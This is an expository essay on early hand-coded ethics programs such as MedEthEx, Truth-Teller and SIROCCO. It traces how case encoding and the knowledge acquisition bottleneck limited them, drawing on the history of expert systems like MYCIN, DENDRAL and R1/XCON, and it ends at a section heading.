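# Hand-Coded Case Features and the Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck in Ethical Reasoning Programs

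## What an ethical reasoning program is given, and what it works out

An ethical reasoning program judges an ethical dilemma or compares one dilemma with another. Researchers have built such programs since the early 1990s, some to help people think through hard choices and some in the hope that the same techniques would one day let machines follow ethical principles themselves. The field is now called machine ethics, or computational machine ethics. Most of its early programs could not read text, so a person read the story of the dilemma, decided what mattered in it, and entered that as a short list of reasons, labels or numbers. The program then reasoned over the list.

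*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a patient who will probably die of an infection unless he takes an antibiotic, which is almost certain to cure it. He is a mentally competent adult and refuses the drug because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. His doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. The three researchers hold that the doctor should accept it, because the decision is fully the patient's own and concerns his own body.

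MedEthEx, the program they built for refusals of this type, receives six whole numbers and none of that story. Each number is positive if an action satisfies a duty and negative if it violates it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), −2 for beneficence (doing good) and +2 for respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide for himself). Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1 on the same duties.

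In the usual terms for such systems, the *case* is the refusal together with the doctor's two options. A *feature* is any property of the case that has a place in the program's input, such as harm to the patient. The *feature vocabulary* is the complete list of features the program allows, which here is three duties, each with a few permitted levels. Each of the six numbers is a *duty intensity*. Turning the story into these numbers is *encoding*, and the person who does it is the *encoder*. The program receives no information about anything that has no feature, such as the patient's religion. A man of ninety who had thought about refusing for months and felt ready to die might well be encoded as the same six numbers. Perhaps the two men deserve the same answer, but the encoder would have treated them alike before the program ran.

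MedEthEx then subtracts the scores of one action from the scores of the other and checks the differences against a rule, which it learned from a *case base*, a stock of cases that ethicists had already decided. Its builders judge whether an answer is correct by *expert consensus*, the agreement of ethicists on the right action. For MedEthEx, the consensus came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own philosopher, whose views reflect a general consensus, according to Anderson and colleagues. That is a small number of experts, though few medical ethicists would dispute the answer in the antibiotic case.

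Most of the ethical thinking goes into the encoding. To enter +2 for autonomy, the encoder must believe that the patient understands his situation, that neither other people nor a lack of money is constraining him, and that he is not acting from pain, irrational fear or values that he will probably drop later. If the encoder suspects that a domineering relative has pushed the patient into refusing, the autonomy score for accepting the refusal falls from +2 to +1. That change alone reverses the program's answer, so that the doctor should try again. Anderson and colleagues describe getting the needed data as a problem for AI in general. They give it as one reason for starting with a program that advises people, since its user can supply the data when prompted.

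The reasoning can be simpler still. An earlier program by the same team, JEREMY, applies the utilitarian theory of Jeremy Bentham, on which the right action is the one that brings the greatest net pleasure. For each person whom an action affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, worth +2 to −2, and one of three likelihoods, worth 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two and adds up the products. If one person has an even chance of great pleasure (2 × 0.5) and another will very likely feel mild displeasure (−1 × 0.8), the action scores 0.2. From this the team concluded that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people can, "given the same data that human beings would need". The condition carries nearly all of the difficulty. (The team moved on from JEREMY for a different reason: most ethicists reject a theory that could permit killing one person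 to save five.)

### Two schools of ethics behind the programs

The programs fall into two families: case-based programs, which compare the encoded case with stored ones, and duty-based programs, such as MedEthEx, which work from scores for duties. Each family's method comes from a school of moral philosophy that had developed it for people to use.

Casuistry is the method of settling a moral question by comparing it with questions already settled. It declined after 1650, once it was clear that rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions, and Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin did much to revive it with their book *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994) likens it to the way judges work from precedent. A casuist starts from paradigm cases, whose answers nobody disputes, and asks how the new case resembles them and where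 it differs. For example, a cancer patient turns down chemotherapy that would give him a few more months because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. Anderson and colleagues hold that his doctor should try again. Like the man who refuses antibiotics for an infection, he is refusing treatment that would prolong his life. But only the cancer patient misunderstands his own condition, so his case is a poor precedent for the other. In computer science, case-based reasoning automates this kind of comparison over encoded cases.

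Beauchamp objects that facts alone never determine which resemblances between cases matter. Suppose that one person will die without another's bone marrow. No number of further facts settles what the other person ought to do until somebody adds a value premise, for example that people ought to help others survive by donating marrow. On this view, prior values pick out the features of a case that matter. Beauchamp was defending his own principles against the casuists, but Jonsen concedes much of the point when he allows that cases come with maxims, short moral rules, and that the casuist's work is to find which maxim should rule. The problem is worse for a case-based program, because it can compare cases only along the features its designers chose in advance, while a human casuist can notice halfway through a comparison that something unexpected matters.

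Jonsen also helped devise a procedure much like encoding. With the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade, he sorted the facts of a hard clinical case into four boxes: medical indications, patient preferences, quality of life and contextual features. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares the procedure to the history and physical examination that every medical student learns. Unlike an encoding such as +2, the boxes keep the sentences that describe the case, so colleagues can reread and dispute them.

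The duty-based family goes back to the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He should break it, but the promise still has some moral weight. Ross calls such an obligation a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. He lists fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making good one's wrongs), gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and nonmaleficence. He considers nonmaleficence more binding than beneficence. He offers the list "without claiming completeness or finality", and philosophers still disagree about how many duties to count. On the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), only five of the duties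 are basic, and justice and self-improvement are not among them.

Ross gives no formula for resolving conflicts between duties. He says a person should study the situation as fully as possible and form an opinion, which he insists is never more than an opinion. He compares this to judging whether a poem is beautiful on the whole, which nobody deduces from its particular beauties and defects. Anderson and colleagues consider the lack of a formula the main gap in the theory, because a person could rationalize almost anything by declaring the convenient duty the stronger one. Their program learns a rule from decided cases that leads from the duties to a verdict, which Ross thought no rule could do. Such a rule does make rationalizing harder, but on Ross's view it could only summarize opinions about the cases so far.

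In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and James Childress group the obligations of medical ethics under four principles, which are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. As with Ross's duties, any of the four can give way when it conflicts with another. Beauchamp says the principles are too abstract to apply directly, so people have to specify them by adding content as new situations come up. For example, he suggests a rule that a doctor who also does research on her own patients may fill both roles only if she tells the patients about them and about any conflict of interest. This duty of disclosure did not exist until someone saw the need for it. MedEthEx uses three of the four principles, with meanings fixed in advance for one type of dilemma.

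### Four meanings of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The knowledge acquisition bottleneck is the difficulty of getting knowledge out of people and into a formal representation, when this difficulty limits a program more than its reasoning does. The phrase became familiar through Edward Feigenbaum's work on expert systems, which apply rules elicited from human specialists. For ethics programs, it can refer to four problems that need different remedies: the labour of encoding, a vocabulary that lacks a needed term, too few decided cases, and experts who disagree.

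The most obvious problem is labour. A trained person has to read each story and turn it into code, and the more detailed the code, the longer this takes. Writing six numbers is quick once the encoder has thought the case through, but SIROCCO, a case-based program for engineering ethics, needs the whole sequence of events in a formal language. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) find the same burden in programs that reason with formal logic, whose builders must encode all the relevant information by hand. In principle, enough money and time would solve this problem.

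They would not fill a gap in the vocabulary. If the patient's infection is contagious, that surely bears on what his doctor should do, but MedEthEx defines harm as harm to the patient, so none of the six numbers changes. The designers would have to add a feature for danger to others, and an encoder would then have to score every stored case for it. If Ross and Beauchamp are right that no list of duties is final, gaps like this will keep turning up.

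Decided cases are scarce. Engineering is unusually well supplied, because the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers has analysed and published some 400 cases, but Zhong and colleagues note that material like this is not readily available. A longer list of features makes the scarcity worse. On MedEthEx's scale, the difference between two actions on one duty can take nine values, from −4 to +4. Three duties therefore allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations, four duties 6,561, and Ross's full seven nearly 4.8 million. Most combinations never occur in practice (only 18 are possible in the treatment-refusal dilemma), but the growth is a good reason for designers to keep the list short.

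Finally, the experts may disagree. Anderson and colleagues write that their method can learn a principle "only to the extent that ethical experts agree", and they chose medicine partly because its ethicists agree more than those in other applied fields. They left justice out of their first dilemma, and wanted to see how much consensus would remain once they added it. Better encoding does not help where ethicists have no common answer for the program to learn. Experts can also differ earlier, when they score a case. Two ethicists may both want the doctor to accept the refusal but score the patient's autonomy differently.

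Only a small body of work ran into these problems. In Zhong and colleagues' classification, two papers rely on case-based reasoning and three on inductive logic programming, the technique MedEthEx uses to learn logical rules from examples. The survey is selective, and it puts at least one newer case-based system, a 2024 robot for elder care, in another category, so the true numbers are somewhat higher. Testing is also limited across much of the wider field. Nearly half of the papers that build a program top-down from an ethical theory or a set of rules report no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues call case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" and attribute this to the rise of machine learning, which also works from examples but can handle far more of them.

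MedEthEx learned its rule from four decided cases, while the Moral Machine, an online survey about accidents with self-driving cars, collected more than 40 million decisions from the public. The survey's designers generated the dilemmas from nine factors they had chosen beforehand, such as the ages of the people at risk and whether they were passengers or pedestrians, so they had no stories to encode.

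## Expert systems: the earlier experience with knowledge taken from specialists

The builders of expert systems ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck some twenty years before the first ethics programs, and under better conditions. They had years of funding, specialists close at hand and often a way to check their programs' answers against the world. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called acquiring domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use. He was writing about DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of a molecule from instrument readings, which his group had begun in 1965. In its earliest version even the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, so adding an element meant changing the code. DENDRAL's builders recall this in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter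 of their 1984 book on a later system, MYCIN, and date their first encounter with the problem to a 1970 paper.

Feigenbaum explained that the difficulty mattered so much because, in his group's experience, a program's performance depended mainly on how much specialist knowledge it held and only secondarily on its method of reasoning. DENDRAL could match or beat expert chemists, but only on the few families of molecules for which his collaborators had supplied specialist knowledge.

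### How a specialist's judgment became rules

A knowledge engineer, who usually knew little about the field at the start, interviewed a specialist, wrote rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", ran the program on real cases, showed the specialist the results and interviewed again. With a narrow subject this could go quickly. PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disease from breathing tests, got its 55 rules from one specialist and 100 cases chosen to span the diseases. On 150 new cases its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time.

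To enter one rule in the 1974 version of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis, an engineer typed four conditions in near-English: the organism is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that does not hold a certain violet stain), it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the patient's blood, and the doctor thinks it entered the body through the gut. The engineer then typed the conclusion that the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 9 out of 10. The program translated the rule into its internal form and back into English, splitting "gram-negative rod" into separate conditions for stain and shape, and asked for approval.

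The 9 needed more thought than the rest. The engineers asked specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion after learning that the conditions held. If *h* is the conclusion and *e* the evidence, the answer comes close to

(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)),

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. A doctor whose belief rises from 20 to 92 percent has removed 0.72 of a doubt of 0.80, which gives 0.9. In practice the numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. MYCIN's builders admit this in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book. They could see the sense in keeping likelihood and danger apart, but the specialists were not willing or able to supply that many numbers. They also found that specialists needed no more than four or five degrees of strength. MedEthEx likewise allows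 an action five levels on each duty, and it too packs several judgments into one number.

After writing the first rules, the specialist and the engineer worked in a loop. The specialist said what to add or change, and the engineer made the change, reran old cases to see whether it had caused errors, and discussed any problems with the specialist, who then tried new cases until something went wrong. MYCIN's builders thought the slowness of this loop was one of the key problems in building an expert system. They also spent much of their time, especially in the early years, on work outside the loop, such as changing the code to handle new kinds of knowledge.

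### MYCIN: good advice that no ward used

MYCIN grew to about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts, and it listed 120 organisms as possible causes. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blind test on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with the program had picked from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received, a hundred in all, without knowing that a program had written some of them.

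The raters found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 percent for the faculty members and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member received 50. With only ten cases, it is safest to conclude that MYCIN did as well as the specialists, which was still remarkable.

No doctor ever used MYCIN on a ward. The team planned a trial there but never ran one, and retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. The reasons they gave had little to do with the quality of the rules. A consultation required 50 or 60 typed answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on expensive machines, the doctors at a teaching hospital did not want this kind of help, and the medical funding ended after three years. The team also concedes that a tool covering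 only meningitis and blood infections would not have been worth its cost.

Engineers had to elicit each of MYCIN's rules once, but a doctor had to answer the program's questions again for every patient. An ethics program that relies on an encoder likewise needs someone to code each new case. The MYCIN team tried to reduce the doctor's work by letting the program read a written description of the patient. Most of the facts it picked out were correct, but it missed many others.

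### R1 and the price of keeping rules current

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker whose customers could combine hundreds of components as they wished. R1 checked each order for missing parts and drew diagrams showing how the components fitted together. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the task with ordinary programs.

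In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes a prototype of R1 that had about 250 rules, took three person-months to build, and could configure simple orders by April 1979. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September it had about 750 rules, and he was surprised that the special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six DEC specialists then checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put R1 to work in January 1980, expecting that it would soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly.

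From May to the end of that year, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Roughly two-fifths of the reports came from bad input or mistaken staff. The rest, covering about a quarter of all orders, reflected real faults in R1's rules or component data. McDermott attributed these faults to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. A rewrite had cut the rules to about 500, but by December there were about 850, and DEC had 12 people maintaining and extending the program.

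R1 later became known as XCON. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is about a dozen every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make upkeep easier. Wright (1993) considers upkeep R1's most serious drawback and cites a DEC estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year. Most of this burden presumably came from changes in DEC's products. Medical ethics changes much more slowly, so upkeep should be less of a burden for ethics programs than it was for R1.

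### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems were fragile because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to write it down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He and two colleagues argued in a 1986 article in *AI Magazine* that this would overcome both the fragility and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because a program with enough common sense could learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that the work would take about 350 person-years. Cyc's staff spent well over a thousand and entered millions of assertions.

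Lenat never gave up on Cyc. In 2023, the year he died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that its explicit, checkable reasoning could supply what language models lack. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos considers Cyc a catastrophic failure because it always needed more hand-entered knowledge and could not develop on its own. It is hard for an outsider to decide between them, since, as Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in 2015, nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Others could still reuse parts of the work, as the builders of the ethics program MoralDM did with Cyc's vocabulary.

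### Where the trouble came from

A specialist's knowledge is partly tacit. In Feigenbaum's words, the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is why doctors and scientists train through something like an apprenticeship. He believed that a patient outsider could uncover this knowledge by watching the expert handle many specific problems. PUFF's specialist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from his own rules. DEC's experts wrongly insisted that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task. McDermott concluded that experts could supply what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. This is a problem for fields with few cases, because a program that meets only a handful of dilemmas gives its experts few mistakes to correct.

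Specialists also disagree. In one of the ten meningitis cases, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight raters. The other four wanted a second drug with it and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The team building MYCIN had no method for reconciling experts who thought in different concepts, and its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. Feigenbaum was more optimistic about disagreement, suggesting that the consensus experts reach while building a program may be worth more than the program.

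Unlike an ethics program, a medical program can be checked against something other than opinion. The laboratory eventually identified the organism behind each case of meningitis, so Yu and colleagues could also ask whether a prescription would have worked against it. MYCIN's would have worked in all ten cases. R1's output could be checked in a similar way, since a computer with a missing part does not work.

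Rules interact, although the MYCIN team had hoped that an expert could add one without looking at the others. Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could set a certainty, and some needed to know how the program would combine them. MYCIN ignored any conclusion with a certainty below 0.2. Two rules that each gave 0.1 for *Streptococcus* combined to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so they had no effect on their own, but a third such rule would have raised the total to 0.27. At DEC, hasty additions left R1 with redundant rules and with groups of special rules that one general rule could replace.

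Outside its domain, an expert system can fail suddenly and without warning. The computer scientist John McCarthy, out of mischief, told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around an unborn child, and MYCIN accepted it. Its builders had come across similar errors through their own ignorance of medicine, and they knew of no way to protect the program from a careless or malicious user. A person would have questioned the claim because it conflicts with common knowledge that no one had thought to write into a rule. An ethics program also fails without warning when none of its features represents something that matters in a case.

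### The systems that paid off

Some expert systems were worth the effort of building them. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Chemists at Stanford, other universities and in industry used DENDRAL in their everyday work, often on difficult and new problems, and its results were reported in 25 papers in chemistry journals.

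MYCIN, DENDRAL and R1 were applied to well-chosen problems. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the unrealistic expectations of the time with what real projects had achieved, and proposed guidelines for picking suitable applications. MYCIN's builders listed conditions for the type of reasoning they used. The program should choose from a fixed list of possible answers, the data should describe a single point in time, the subject should be narrow enough to cover in reasonable time, and a small vocabulary should be enough to describe any problem. DENDRAL and R1 instead built up a solution piece by piece, but their subjects were narrow too. McDermott thought the first computer he worked on was "a perfect size", and believed that R1 would probably never have been adopted at DEC if he had started with the company's other main line, which had more than ten times as many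 components.

The successful programs also had the advantage that their cases arrived almost ready-made. R1 started from a purchase order, already a list of components, and DENDRAL and PUFF started mainly from instrument readings, so nobody had to read a story and judge what mattered in it. MYCIN came closer to requiring that judgment, because it asked a doctor dozens of questions, and it was the only one of the four not put into practical use. Four systems are too few to prove the connection, and MYCIN had other handicaps. But an ethics program resembles MYCIN in this respect and is arguably worse off, because it is harder to establish whether a patient's refusal is truly his own than to establish the shape of a bacterium.

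DEC also had a strong financial reason to pay for years of upkeep. It is hard to see who would employ a dozen people to maintain a program that advises on refusals of treatment.

### Learning rules from examples

One remedy for the knowledge acquisition bottleneck was to get knowledge without questioning an expert. MYCIN's team considered building a program to read medical journals, but decided that simplifying the articles for it would take as much intellectual effort as writing the rules directly. Rule induction, in which a program derives general rules from examples, was more promising.

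Feigenbaum's group built META-DENDRAL for this purpose. The program was designed to find rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that measures the fragments. It worked from the spectra of molecules whose structure chemists already knew. It first described every data point as a possible break in the molecule. It then searched for rules, starting with the most general one, that anything can break off from anything. It made this rule more specific step by step and dropped any branch of the search that no evidence supported. Finally, it checked the surviving rules against counterexamples and merged, tightened or loosened them.

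Some of the program's rule sets rivalled those that the group's experts had written, and for one family of complex molecules, whose theory chemists had not fully worked out, it found new rules that a major chemistry journal published. But people had already chosen the language of atoms and bonds in which it expressed both molecules and rules. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, learning from examples may skip the step of conceptualizing the subject if the terms in the existing records are good enough to solve the problem with. Chemistry had such terms and plenty of spectra, while MedEthEx, which also learns from examples, had only four examples.

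In the 2000s, Ivan Bratko and his colleagues at the University of Ljubljana developed another remedy, argument-based machine learning. The expert gives the reason for the answer in a particular example instead of writing general rules, and the program has to learn rules that use that reason. If an ethicist marks one refusal of treatment "accept, because the patient understands what he is refusing", any rule the program learns to explain that case must mention understanding. The program can also pick out the examples it handles worst, so that the expert explains only those, and the expert may introduce a new feature while doing so. This is an improvement because experts can easily give reasons about a particular case. But the method still needs an expert, and someone has to fill in the new feature for all the other examples.

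### Case-based reasoning as a way round the bottleneck

Case-based reasoning seemed to do without rules. A specialist who cannot state general rules can usually recount cases, and many organisations already keep records of them. The program reuses or adapts the solution to the closest stored case, and it can store each newly solved case, so it improves with use. *Case-Based Reasoning*, a review of the field, argues for the method and describes three systems in commercial use.

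Cunningham and Bonzano (1999), in *Knowledge Engineering in a Real World Case-Based Reasoning Application*, also observe that AI researchers had embraced case-based reasoning because it avoids some of the problems of knowledge acquisition. But in their view, building such a program involves both deciding how to represent the problem and supplying a way to get from that representation to a solution. Stored cases remove much of the work on the solution but help far less with the representation, because a program can find similar cases only after somebody has decided which properties make two cases similar. They had met this difficulty in a program for air traffic controllers, who have to separate aircraft on conflicting courses. Choosing the features of a conflict was a substantial task, and they recommend doing it in repeated rounds of trial and revision, much as MYCIN's engineers refined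 their rules.

Others found that a case-based program needs more than cases. *A case study of case-based CBR* reports that coding the program's other knowledge by hand still accounts for a large part of knowledge acquisition work, and it proposes learning that knowledge by case-based reasoning as well. Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, still describe developing these programs as knowledge-intensive and time-consuming, with knowledge engineering as a major challenge.

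Despite this reply, case-based reasoning is still useful, especially where experts agree on particular cases but not on principles, because designers don't have to write rules. But it helps least where the hard part is representing the cases, as it probably is in ethics. A program can tell the cancer patient's refusal from the refusal of antibiotics only if its designers have included a feature for misunderstanding one's own condition, and storing more refusals without that feature will not help.

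## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: ethics cases rewritten in a formal language

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh built two case-based programs for ethics in the 1990s and early 2000s. Ashley had earlier modelled how lawyers argue from past and hypothetical cases. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO takes an engineer's dilemma and finds relevant past cases and provisions of a professional code. A person encoding a case for Truth-Teller mainly lists the reasons for and against telling the truth, while a person encoding one for SIROCCO writes out the events in order in a restricted language.

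### The reasons an encoder gave Victor and Terry

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, work through two dilemmas, each three sentences long. In the first, Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own business, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the second, Terry, a children's baseball coach, finds out halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

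To enter a dilemma, a person first filled a set of roles: the truth teller, the truth receiver, and anyone else the decision affects. Terry is a truth teller, the league authority would receive the truth, and the decision also affects Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams. The encoder then chose the relationships between these people from a hierarchy of about 80, which groups them under broader types such as high-trust and authority relations. Next, the encoder listed the possible actions, which always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it. For both Victor and Terry, not telling means keeping silent. Some cases include another option. Rick, who knows that his father is having an affair, could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother.

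The encoder also had to give the reasons for each action and say whom each reason benefits. Every reason is one of four types: fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these types on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. A reason is altruistic if it benefits someone other than the truth teller, principled if an ethical principle supports it, and more or less critical depending on what is at stake. If the story mentions no grave consequences, the reason's criticality is average.

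Victor's encoding has six reasons, four for telling the client and two for keeping silent. He might tell the client to earn goodwill that helps him later, to spare the client some unknown future harm, or to respect the client's rights to information as a consumer and to know that the lawyer is inexperienced. He might keep silent for the money or for his professional standing. Terry's encoding has four reasons. Telling the truth would set the children an example of honesty and be fair to the other teams, who are playing by the rules. Silence would keep the team's competitive advantage and save Sammie some distress.

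None of these ten reasons is in the stories, so somebody had to think of them. The story about Victor, for example, doesn't mention money, goodwill or anyone's rights. Another encoder might have added that Victor could do the work after a week of study, or that Sammie's teammates might have to forfeit their wins, and Truth-Teller would then have had different reasons to compare. Unlike MedEthEx's six numbers, these reasons are in words that a reader can dispute.

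### From two encodings to a written comparison

McLaren and Ashley based their idea of good moral comparison on casuistry, particularly a step-by-step version by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The last step is to decide which paradigm case the new case most resembles. Truth-Teller makes only the type of comparison needed for that step, and it works in four phases.

The *alignment* phase matches the parts of the two cases. Both include the action of telling the truth, so the program matches those actions directly. Terry's wish to set children an example has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction. Victor's two reasons about the client's rights differ from Terry's reason about the rules of the game, but all three come under fairness in the hierarchy of reasons, so the program records an abstract match between them.

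In the *qualification* phase, the program adjusts how much each reason matters. It assigns high levels of trust and duty to Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience, because that duty holds between a professional adviser and a client. It assigns average levels to Terry's duty to the players on other teams. Both reasons are altruistic, principled and of average criticality. The program treats reason X as stronger than reason Y if X is more critical, or if X rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Victor's reason rates higher on trust and duty and the same on the others, so the program marks fairness as a stronger reason in his case.

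This rule often cannot rank two reasons. If Victor's reason had been selfish, for example, it would have been ahead on trust and duty but behind on altruism, so neither reason would have counted as stronger. That is sensible, since nobody has a good way to weigh trust against altruism, but it means the program cannot determine which reason is stronger in many of the conflicts that people find hard.

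During *marshaling* the program decides which similarities and differences to present. It assigns each pair of cases to one of five contexts: the cases have similar reasons on both sides, similar reasons on one side only, or no similar reasons, or they are alike because both have critical consequences, or hard to compare because only one does. The Victor and Terry cases share a general reason for telling the truth (fairness) and one for silence (benefit), so the program presents these first and then the differences.

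The *interpretation* phase turns the selected material into prose using a network of sentence patterns that has a separate part for each context. In the finished text, the case for honesty is stronger for Victor in one respect, because of the trust between a lawyer and a client. It is stronger for Terry in several others: he would set an example to children, he would probably give up only a small advantage, and all his reasons for telling the truth are principled and altruistic, whereas Victor may be hoping for future business.

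The program's text is quite different when it compares Victor with Josh. A wanted murderer has asked Josh for the address of the murderer's last surviving ex-wife. Josh's decision is a matter of life and death, so Truth-Teller treats the pair as hard to compare. It describes the danger to the woman and then lists Victor's less critical reasons, without weighing honesty in one case against honesty in the other. McLaren and Ashley wanted this sensitivity to context, which a fixed template for all pairs would not have produced.

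### Five ethicists grade the comparisons

Five professional ethicists marked 22 comparison texts from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. Truth-Teller generated 20 of them from pairs of cases picked at random, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor wrote one each. The graders knew that some texts were by people and some by a program, but not which were which. McLaren and Ashley asked them to mark the texts like short answers by undergraduates and to overlook clumsy wording. The graders then marked five comparisons between Victor's case and other cases as a single set.

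| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program (mean) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people (mean) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program on Victor (graded as a set) | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One of the human texts had the highest mean ratings, 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 on the other two scales. The other must therefore have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, not far above the program's average, and two of the program's texts scored higher than it on every scale. McLaren and Ashley concluded that Truth-Teller makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as people's. They also acknowledged that two human texts are too few and that the people and the program had not written about the same pairs of cases.

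The graders marked finished texts, so their scores reflect both the quality of the program's comparison and the quality of the reasons the encoder had entered. If a text mentions that Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, it is because a person noticed this and entered it. The test used only one encoder, so we can't tell how much the scores depended on that person's choices.

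McLaren and Ashley do not say how many cases Truth-Teller stored, and the number cannbe worked out from the size of the test, since 20 different pairs could come from as few as seven cases. Truth-Teller compares only two cases at a time, so it could work with a small stock. But anyone who wanted to compare a new dilemma with the old ones had to encode it first.

One of two criticisms shared by several graders was that the program never considers "what if" questions. It treats the facts as fixed, while an ethicist thinking about Victor would soon ask what he should do if the client were desperate, or if an experienced colleague were willing to check his work. McLaren and Ashley thought that answering such questions would take a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors. They considered adding factors, the features used in Ashley's legal work and in CATO, a later legal program.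 Adding them would have meant more work for the encoder on every case.

The graders also tended to question the abstract matches. For example, the program matched "to enhance professional status" with "to realize a financial gain" because both produce benefit, and one grader objected. McLaren and Ashley wondered whether the hierarchy needed a more specific type, such as selfish benefits at work, or whether people look for exact matches when they think about ethics. On either explanation, the problem is in the hierarchy, which its designers fixed before the program compared any cases, so an encoder can't correct it by describing a case more carefully.

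### A language for engineering cases

McLaren and Ashley later called their earlier way of representing cases "impoverished" because it recorded the issues in a case but not what had happened. They described its successor in a 1999 paper in *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development*. SIROCCO stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes. They use "operationalize" to mean connecting a principle with concrete facts so that people can apply it.

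SIROCCO's cases come from the Board of Ethical Review, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created in 1954 to give expert opinions on how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board now has seven members, all licensed engineers. When SIROCCO was built, the board had published about 400 opinions, and it has now published more than 650, on subjects including gifts, plagiarism, political contributions, public safety and criticism of other engineers. The code had 74 provisions when SIROCCO was built. Most were very general, and some conflicted with others.

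This range made a list of scores or reasons look inadequate. McLaren and Ashley considered natural language the ideal medium for describing ethics cases, but the case-based programs of 1999 could not process complex text (today's language models can process the board's opinions directly). As a compromise, they devised the Ethics Transcription Language, in which an encoder retells the case as a numbered list of short sentences. Its vocabulary has 70 types of actors and objects, 190 *fact primitives* and 11 *time qualifiers*.

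A fact primitive is a verb phrase for an action or a state of affairs, such as *hires the services of* or *collects test samples from*. It has a subject and up to two further slots. The encoder can fill a slot with another fact, for instance to record what someone knows or believes. Each fact also needs at least one time qualifier, which places it in relation to other facts, such as after the conclusion of fact 9 or during fact 2. The order often matters for blame, since an engineer who conceals a danger must have known about it beforehand. Truth-Teller's encodings cannot record this order.

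### One case and its transcription

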